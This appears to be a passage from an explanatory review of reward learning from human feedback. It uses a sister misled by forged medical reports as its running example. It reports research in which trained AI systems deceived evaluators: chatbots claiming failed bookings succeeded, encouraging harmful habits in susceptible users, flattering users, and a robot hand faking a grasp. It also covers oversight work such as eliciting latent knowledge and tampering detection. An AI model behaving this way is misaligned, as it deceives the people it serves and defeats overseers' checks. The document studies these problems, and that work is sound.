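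Sometimes the structure of the task does rule it out. In the example with the silent package, other logs show clearly what happened, so the learner can use them to determine the value of doing nothing after the first installation. The user's feedback on the silent log gives the average value of doing nothing and succeeding quietly, so the learner can work out the value of a quiet success by subtraction. In the driver example, however, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Feedback gives only the average value of the two cases, so a learner may assign a very high reward to success with suppression, which would lead the agent to hide errors.

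Lang and colleagues tested the fix in four settings where standard RLHF had failed. A simulated user supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible histories.

| Setting | Best policy | Standard RLHF | With the user's limited view modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver task, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| Driver task, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Stop | Install, show errors | Stop |
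| Silent package, trusting user | Install quietly | Skip | Install quietly |
| Silent package, distrustful user | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

Modelling the user's limited view gave the best policy in three of the four cases. The ambiguity would lead us to expect the one failure. But the ambiguity is also present in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. So the theory explains only two of the three successes, both in the task where there is no ambiguity.

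They call the experiment a proof of concept. The repair depends on knowing $B$, which differs from person to person. Small errors in $B$ cause only small errors in the learned return when the ambiguity vanishes. If ambiguity remains, some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than maximising $G_{\text{obs}}$.

They also acknowledge that real people don't choose by computing expected returns, and that nobody has beliefs about complete sequences of states in a complex environment. They regard their assumptions as optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

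Their model also makes a simplifying assumption that matters for the sister, which is that what a person observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. This leaves out cases where the AI tells people how things are going, such as a system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing. We can still include forged reports by counting the text on the sister's screen as part of the state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) instead lets the person's observations depend directly on what the assistant does.

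The learner may also see only part of the situation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes that a reward model that scores only the current observation cannot distinguish situations that look alike but have different histories, and proposes scoring the learner's beliefs about the hidden state instead. The sister's assistant could face both problems if neither she nor the assistant has any evidence about the brother besides the reports.

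### Misread features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about complete histories with beliefs about features. A person assigns each feature a value and judges a piece of work by the features she believes it has. The model also covers people who see everything but don't understand it, such as a programmer who reads every line of a program and misses a security flaw.

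Suppose a code reviewer values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −10, and the learner has correct information about which flaws she missed. If she missed all of them, her scores contain no information about how she values flaws. A reward function that favours flaws would fit her scores as well as the true one.

Suppose we add a program whose flaw she does notice. She gives it $2 - 10 = -8$, while a program that works equally well but has a flaw she missed gets 2. If the learner's model of her says she noticed both flaws, two equivalent programs have very different scores. With a correct model of what she noticed, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −10 and apply this to the program she misjudged. So people can sometimes teach the right reward despite their mistakes, as long as the learner models those mistakes correctly.

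More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of the combinations people believe they see. They also show that a broader model can replace an exact model of the person if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the exact model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI systems, but report no experiments.

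In the sister's case, the method would need a record of which reports fooled her. An assistant that wrote the forgeries would have that record, but the engineers who have to check its reward might not.

### Asking the AI what it knows

Engineers could try to give the person true beliefs instead of correcting for her false ones. The assistant may know that a report is forged. If it told her, she would judge the outcome and not the appearance. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report what it knows in such cases.

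Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

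The natural way to train it is on easy cases, where people are certain of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly. Two different reporters would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* works out what the predictor represents about the room and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

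The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. When the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers that it is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. The two correspond to the outcome and experience hypotheses, except that they concern what is true instead of what someone wants. If people make even one mistake in the training answers, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake.

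Installing more cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on it, since a more capable system might find plans that fool every camera. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag.

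Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their argument doesn't show that a human simulator is the likely result. They find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural way to answer, since the predictor already models the scene. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

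Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable, and they generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. They prove two results about training that rewards answers according to the evaluator's best guess.

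A robustly capable agent does as well as possible on the training objective under any change of circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and they follow a learnable pattern, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the objective rewards agreement with the evaluator. This result matches the case where the sister believes a forged report and the assistant learns from her approval.

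The other result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others may then produce an evaluation simulator. This matches the year of honest reports, when both hypotheses fit. Here the theorem establishes only a risk, because real training methods do favour some agents, and these might be of either kind. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings instead of only its answers.

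Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't solve the translation problem in the diamond example. They note that an honest answer may be hard even to define when the question refers to something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, with the quality marked, and then asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The proposal draws on evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. For the sister's assistant, the training might include her own judgements, her cousin's after a visit and those of a doctor who had examined the brother. But the assistant would still have to work out what "ideal" means from evaluators who can all be fooled.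 The same training data could fit both "what is true" and "what someone even harder to fool than the doctor would believe".

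## Is experience really comparable to a spurious feature?

The brake light is a by-product of the driver's action, whereas the medical report helps cause the sister's action. In the car, a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, and the braking switches on the light. In the brother's case, his health changes, the doctors write a report, and his sister reads it, forms a belief, and decides what to do.

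The difference matters for the kind of interventions de Haan and colleagues describe. Switching the brake light on or off doesn't change the driver's braking, but changing the reports changes what the sister does. If someone forged a cheerful report when her brother was ill, she would leave his treatment alone, and if someone forged a grim one when he was well, she would go to the consultant.

### What the intervention test finds

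A fuller version of the experiment would set his health and the report separately, without telling her.

| Brother's health | Report | What the sister does |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Good | Leaves the treatment alone |
| Well | Bad | Calls the consultant |
| Ill | Good | Leaves the treatment alone |
| Ill | Bad | Calls the consultant |

Her decision follows the report in every row, whatever her brother's health. A learner that relied on this test would therefore keep the report as a true cause of her behaviour and discard his health, even if his health were all she cared about. The masking algorithm of Pfrommer and colleagues would also keep the reports, because they designed it never to mask an observation that influences the expert.

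This is the right result for imitation, because the sister responds to the reports and an imitator of her should too. The error comes from using the same test to find out what she values. In imitation learning, the target is her action, and the report is a true cause of it. In reward learning, the target is her reward. If the outcome hypothesis is right, her brother's health determines both her reward and the report, and the report is a nuisance feature because it has no influence on her reward.

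So the analogy with the brake light can still hold, but the same remedy doesn't work here. An experimenter can watch the driver's foot while changing the light, but can't watch the sister's reward while changing the reports, because only her choices are visible, and the reports do cause those choices.

### Causes of a choice and aims of the chooser

A pilot flying through cloud relies on the altimeter. If a mechanic secretly set it to read 500 feet too high, the pilot would fly 500 feet too low. A model that predicted the pilot's actions from the altimeter reading would stay accurate after any such secret change. Its accuracy would clearly not mean that the pilot wants the needle to point at a certain number, or would want someone to glue it there.

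The word "secret" is important here. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes an agent can adapt to from changes it can't. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so heading right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If someone secretly moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse keeps heading right and succeeds only 30% of the time. If the mouse can learn about the change, it starts heading left, which is evidence that it was after the cheese all along.

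The table above contains only secret changes, so it shows which information the sister uses but not what she uses it for. Suppose she learned that the reports were no longer connected to her brother's condition. If she then stopped reading them and phoned the clinic, that would be evidence against her wanting the reports themselves.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention using a similar idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy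 the car.

Suppose the sister pays for an operation, her brother recovers, and a good report arrives. She would not have paid if she had believed he would recover without the operation, but she would still have paid if she had believed only that a good report would arrive without it. By this definition, she intends his recovery, and the report is a side effect.

However, the definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive anyway. Similarly, when the sister orders a scan to decide whether her brother needs surgery, she intends to get the result, because she would cancel the scan if she learned that the same accurate result was coming from elsewhere. So the definition can separate what she intends from side effects, but it doesn't show whether she wants the result for its own sake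 or for what it lets her do.

### When people do want the experience

People value some experiences for their own sake. They pay for concerts and hot baths because of how these feel, and a learner that always favoured the outcome hypothesis would misinterpret these choices.

Suppose the brother is recovering at home and asks the assistant for his favourite curry every Friday. The curry tastes good and nourishes him, so his requests fit either motive. As in the earlier model, suppose that getting what he wants is worth 10. Cooking takes 3 units of effort, and a tasteless nutrient drink takes 1. An assistant that had learned that he wanted nourishment would value the curry at 7 and the drink at 9, so it would send the drink. If he wanted the taste, the drink is worth −1 to him. These are the same numbers as for a forged report that looks as good as an honest one, but with the two hypotheses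 exchanged. In that case, the assistant had learned that the sister wanted the experience, and it deceived her because she wanted the outcome.

An example from Tomasik (2014) shows that whether something counts as fake depends on the aim. An animal relying on a simple sense of sweetness can't recognise a convincing artificial sweetener as fake, whereas a person with a better model of the world can read the label. But the sweetener is fake only as a source of sugar, and someone who just wants a sweet taste gets what they want from it.

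Mental-state theories of welfare hold that how well someone's life goes depends only on their mental states. Hedonism, the best-known version, counts only pleasure and suffering. These theories are somewhat plausible because if the brother recovered and his sister never heard about it, it is hard to say how her own life would have gone better. The best-known objection is that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a perfect but unreal life.

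If a mental-state theory is right and the assistant's job is to promote the sister's welfare, the outcome, her brother's health, is the misleading correlate. It usually accompanies what is good for her but adds nothing to her welfare unless it affects what she experiences. An assistant that valued his health for her sake might spend her savings on improvements she would never notice.

But a theory of welfare concerns what is good for the sister, and she may want other things as well. People often give up some of their own comfort for a relative. Tomasik draws a related distinction between hedonistic utilitarians, who count pleasure and suffering, and preference utilitarians, who count all of a person's preferences, including those that don't concern the person's own welfare. Even if hedonism is true, a learner trying to explain the sister's choices can't assume that they all aim at her own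 welfare.

Her brother has experiences too, so a hedonist who cared about both of them would object to leaving him in pain, however comforting the reports were. In this case, a mental-state theory would support forging the reports instead of treating him only if the assistant considered her welfare alone.

### When a learner treats means as ends

The sister may also value a good report only as evidence of healthy months ahead, and a learner can mistake this for valuing the report itself. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this confusion with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

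To make this precise, let $r$ be the true reward of a state and $V_*$ its value, meaning the reward to expect from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average, if the agent acts as well as possible. A learned reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The formal example generalises the earlier cycle of a long wait, an unpleasant intermediate state and a valuable goal. The agent waits in a common state, which it leaves with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and receives a large reward, $M$, at the goal.

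With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the wait in the common state lasts ten steps on average, so a full cycle takes twelve steps and earns 19, or about 1.58 per step. If we set the value of the common state to zero, the other values follow.

| | Common state | Intermediate state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward $r$ | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value $V_*$ | 0 | 15.8 | 18.4 |

The intermediate state is unpleasant, but its value is nearly as high as the goal's because the goal is one step away. If the learner completely mistakes value for reward ($\beta = 1$), staying there seems to earn 15.8 per step, compared with only about 2.9 for completing cycles. The agent therefore stays there, which is the worst possible result.

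With these numbers, the agent stays whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.17. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the threshold falls to about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that no fixed degree of conflation is safe in this example, because a large enough goal and a long enough wait always lead to the worst behaviour.

When the standard method learns from comparisons of single steps, the case described earlier, the conflation is complete. The agent in the example then gets stuck whenever

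$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2},$$

which is only 1.12 when $\epsilon = 0.1$. The intermediate state costs 1, so almost any goal worth pursuing is large enough.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this failure likely:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

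They point to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human choices stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It might get a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, again and again, without building up to a cure, because a cured patient would leave. But their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They leave a more general result to future work and expect their formal definition to be too strict for real learned rewards.

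Medical tests fit both conditions. The brother can recover from a particular illness only once, but the assistant can order another scan every week. Each scan costs money and makes him uncomfortable. If the sister preferred courses of care that ended in a clear scan, the assistant might learn to treat clear scans as a goal in themselves and keep ordering more, which it could do without forging any results.

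Climbing the ladder brings the agent closer to the key, but a clear scan doesn't make the brother any healthier. The sister values the scan for what she learns from it. In *Reward Learning*, lecture notes on this work, Van Roy (2025) raises the complication that people may attach rewards to states they construct in their minds from what they observe, so a learner has to work out what those states are as well as how much they are worth. The sister constructs the state "he is recovering" from the reports. A learner that has only the reports may attach the value of that state to the reports' wording.

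One remedy is to let the learner represent prospects separately from reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people judge part of a course of events by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The sum is the reward along the way, and $V(s_T)$ is the person's estimate of what will follow the final state. Someone who wants to win at chess may prefer sequences in which the opponent loses a queen. This model can attribute the preference to $V$ and reserve the reward for winning. Marklund and Van Roy prove, under two axioms about preferences, that the resulting reward function matches the person's goals even if the person is wrong about what will happen next.

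The two terms lead to different predictions about how the sister will judge a course of care that includes a good report in the second week but later ends in a relapse. If she values the report in itself, it still improves the whole course, because reward counts wherever it occurs. But if she values it only for the future it promises, the relapse cancels its appeal, because $V$ counts only at the end.

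This separates means from ends but not outcomes from experiences. As long as the doctors are honest, a good report in the second week comes with a week of good health, and she may value either one, so the weight on experience, $w$, remains unknown. The theorem allows for mistaken beliefs about the future, but a forged report gives her a mistaken belief about the present.

### Internal reward signals and desires about the world

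Another argument for the experience hypothesis comes from how brains work. The sister's brain has no direct access to her brother's health. Whatever trains her desires must be a signal inside her own head, so perhaps that signal is what she really wants.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* offers a way to resist this conclusion. The essay divides a learning system into an agent with desires and a "demon" that edits them. The agent starts with no desires. If it comes to desire an event by 10 points, but the reward signal is −5 when the event happens, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses simple rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. The whole system maximises reward, but the agent makes plans to get the things it has come to desire, such as food or friendship.

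The agent could also come to desire the reward signal, but the essay gives two reasons why this desire may be weak or absent. First, credit may go mainly to things that happen slightly before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal doesn't come before the reward. Second, once one concept predicts a reward, no error remains to correct. For example, a child who has learned that candy predicts a certain reward later learns that some neural signals predict it equally well, but this doesn't make her want the neural signals.

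Tomasik reaches a similar view from the evolution of motivation. Simple animals learn from raw stimuli, but more sophisticated ones get reward from their beliefs about the world and try to change the world accordingly. His example utility function gives a person's own happiness a weight of 1 and a brother's 0.5. If relief adds 4 to the sister's happiness and recovery adds 10 to her brother's, a real recovery is worth $4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 9$ to her. If she believes a forged report of his recovery, the result is worth only 4 to her, although it feels the same.

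According to Tomasik, agents of this kind judge a plan by the beliefs and values they have before they carry it out. The sister would therefore reject a plan to deceive her if someone described it in advance, even though she would be content once deceived. Her preference for the truth keeps her from choosing to deceive herself, but it doesn't stop an assistant from deceiving her without asking first.

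A learner could weigh her motives correctly and still go wrong by assuming that more flattering reports would keep adding relief. In this example, $4/9$ of the value of a recovery comes from her own relief, well above the earlier threshold of 0.05 for adding exaggerated reports to treatment.

Neither essay reports experiments on people's desires, and Tomasik calls his argument speculative. *Model-based RL* also suggests that the brain may tend to give credit to simple functions of sensory input, which might help explain why some desires are about tastes and sensations. The two accounts show how desires can be about the world even though the brain computes reward internally, but they don't show that all desires are about the world.

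If the assistant learned in the same way, the order of events could mislead it. The sister cared about her brother long before she read any reports about him, but the assistant might see the reports first. Once it could predict her choices from the reports' wording, taking his health into account could reduce its error only slightly.

### Concepts that language models already have

In the models so far, the learner chooses between two raw inputs, health and reports. An assistant built on a language model, however, has been trained on many stories about people who were furious to discover that a relative's doctor had lied to them. It may already represent the brother's real recovery as distinct from a reassuring report, and it may predict that most sisters want the recovery, without having to work this out from a year of her decisions.

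This is a strong objection to treating the two hypotheses as equally likely from the start. General knowledge about people could supply the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. But the same text also contains the concepts of reassurance and peace of mind, which makes the experience hypothesis easier to represent too. And having a concept doesn't make it the one that training rewards, just as knowing about neural signals didn't make the child want them.

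*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this reply. The researchers tested a language model, Llama-3-8b, as a shopping assistant before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, the customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled the assistant's information about whether the cheapest product had it.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
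|---|---|---|
| Claimed the feature was present when its information didn't settle the question | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Claimed the feature was present when it knew the feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Said the feature was absent when it knew this | 61.9% | 25.8% |

To estimate the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. They conclude that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Multiple-choice answers are an indirect measure of belief, and Llama-3-8b is a small model by current standards. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model had learned that customers wanted the feature itself. But it is relevant to the objection, because training for satisfaction taught the model to make the pleasing claim even though it could still largely identify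 whether a product had the feature.

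## Have trained systems exploited the gap between appearance and outcome?

Other trained systems besides the shopping assistant have won approval for things they hadn't delivered. Such behaviour can arise in at least three ways, but only one of them is the mistake that the brake light analogy predicts.

The system may have fooled the people who judged it into approving bad results, and a learner that fitted their judgements perfectly would approve of those results too. Alternatively, the judgements may have been accurate, but the learner attached reward to how successes looked or felt rather than to the successes themselves. This case, in which the reward is based on experience, is the one that resembles the brake light. Or the system may have exploited a flaw unrelated to what anyone saw or felt, such as a reward that covered only part of the task.

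A learned reward can also favour good appearances because the human judges were fooled, as the theory of judging from partial observations showed. So a reward like this doesn't prove that the learner made the mistake. We also have to know whether the judges judged correctly.

### The robot hand

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on a reward fitted to people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People kept comparing new clips throughout training. One robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

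OpenAI's research announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

The evaluators were judging a three-dimensional scene from a flat image, and their false labels are enough to explain what the hand learned. The fix doesn't rule out a reward based on the evaluators' experience, though. The added lines showed the evaluators where the hand really was, but they also made a false grasp look different from a real one, so even a reward that depended only on appearance would have changed. OpenAI gives no figures for this case.

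The same research includes a clear example of an unrelated flaw. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its volleys went on almost endlessly. This happened because the learned reward captured only part of the real one. The agent could not have fooled a judge, since the preferences in these tests came from a program that followed the game's real score.

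### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same problem in language models, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In APPS, it had to write a program to solve a given problem.

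For QuALITY, they trained one model on a reward that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments, and another on a general reward fitted to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For APPS, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

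| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last two rows count only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the increase.

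The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the errors either. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the official tests and its mistake was easy to find.

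This is direct evidence that trained models can fool people, but much weaker evidence about what the models' rewards depended on. These evaluators judged only the finished models, so their mistakes did not affect training. The APPS reward was a pair of tests, so there was no learned model of human reward that could have depended on people's experiences. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

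### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that ordinary RLHF would have had these effects. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model received only a short piece of the passage. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, judged that 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. If the language model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the language model can improve its score only by sounding right. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

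They then trained a newer language model on the general reward, with the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. They no longer found reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls.

They blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking, but their own results don't quite support this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return. So the full passages explain the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may have been enough to stop the hacking.

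Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found that the APPS code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. This could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't retrain that model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen's paper never mentions this.

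The evaluators' error rates remain valid measurements of how far these particular models misled people. They no longer tell us much about ordinary RLHF.

The faulty set-up resembles the sister's case in one respect. The people whose evaluations trained the task-specific reward model had information about the passage that the reward model lacked. Even when they judged an argument by whether it was true, the reward model could learn only how true arguments sound, just as an assistant that sees only the text of the reports can learn only what good reports look like. But those people could also be wrong, so some of the reward model's errors may have come from their mistakes.

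### Training on users' approval

The critics accept that systems trained on their users' approval have learned to mislead those users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this that Carroll had helped to lead. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, to give answers that would get a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

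In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried.

In a second setting, which resembled therapy, users wanted support for a harmful habit and rated encouragement highly, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. In all of these settings, the harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion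 parameters.

The booking users gave good ratings only because they didn't know about the failure. The therapy users weren't misinformed about what the chatbot had done, and their ratings measured how much they liked its answers. The chatbot maximised their immediate satisfaction without misreading any data, because the researchers had designed the users to reward encouragement and trained the chatbot directly on their ratings, with no separate reward model to infer, correctly or not, what the users wanted.

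### Targeting the susceptible minority

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. The descriptions of susceptible users implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied they were independent. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

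The sister's assistant could likewise send her forged reports and send honest ones to a cousin who visits the hospital. Anyone who checked the cousin's reports would find nothing wrong. Similarly, standard tests of the chatbots for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even when every user in training had been susceptible, and in the 2% case the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

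Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it raised the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove it from the training data if the chatbot's behaviour seemed harmful. The researchers tried versions of this filter based on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and another that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the therapy and politics settings, filtering removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour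 from the borderline conversations that remained.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking. The chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This is harder to detect than a lie, and a user who decides not to travel may never find out that the booking failed.

The researchers also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often wrote that it would manipulate the user for the user's own good. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a language model reaches its answer, so we can't conclude from this that the chatbot was aiming for either the users' welfare or their approval.

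All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly training on real people's ratings would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. Using simulated users is less of a weakness given the 2% result, which requires only that a few real users would reward harmful answers.

### Detecting tampered measurements

If engineers could tell when the evidence behind an approval was false, they could discard that approval. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test whether a classifier can learn to detect such false evidence. Each example includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. One dataset is a simplified version of the diamond example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, with three checks on whether the diamond is still in its vault. The outcomes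 in the other three are whether an AI in a story actually made its target profit, whether a text meets a certain condition, and whether a program is correct.

The trusted part of the data contains only examples in which every measurement agrees with the truth. It represents situations people understand well enough to rule out tampering, such as early training, when an AI still imitates human demonstrations. The untrusted part represents later behaviour that people can no longer follow. Some of its examples are fakes, in which every measurement is positive although the result didn't occur, and the classifier isn't given labels that identify them.

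Trusted data of this kind resemble the year of honest reports, because truth and appearance coincide in both. Unlike the sister's choices, the measurements in the untrusted part sometimes disagree with one another, which is a sign that something has interfered with them.

Roger and colleagues looked inside language models trained to predict the measurements for information that separated real successes from fakes. They scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake, so guessing scores 0.5.

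- On the diamond examples, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers.
- On the stories, the best method learned from examples whose measurements disagreed with one another. It beat the baselines but remained far below the classifier trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect.
- On the text conditions, the same method was clearly better than the baselines but again well short of that classifier.
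- On program correctness, every method scored low, and the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods.

On the stories, some classifiers that learned to recognise success only from the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fakes above real successes. They had not learned to track the outcome, even though their labels were accurate. A classifier that relied only on the measurements would score about 0.5, because the measurements are all positive for both real successes and fakes. Some other feature of the stories must therefore have misled these classifiers.

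The researchers put the tampering into the examples, and no AI learned to tamper to get a reward. The classifiers were learning whether something had happened, not whether anyone wanted it. So the experiment tests a possible safeguard against false appearances, but it can't show that a reward learner would come to value those appearances.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

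The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

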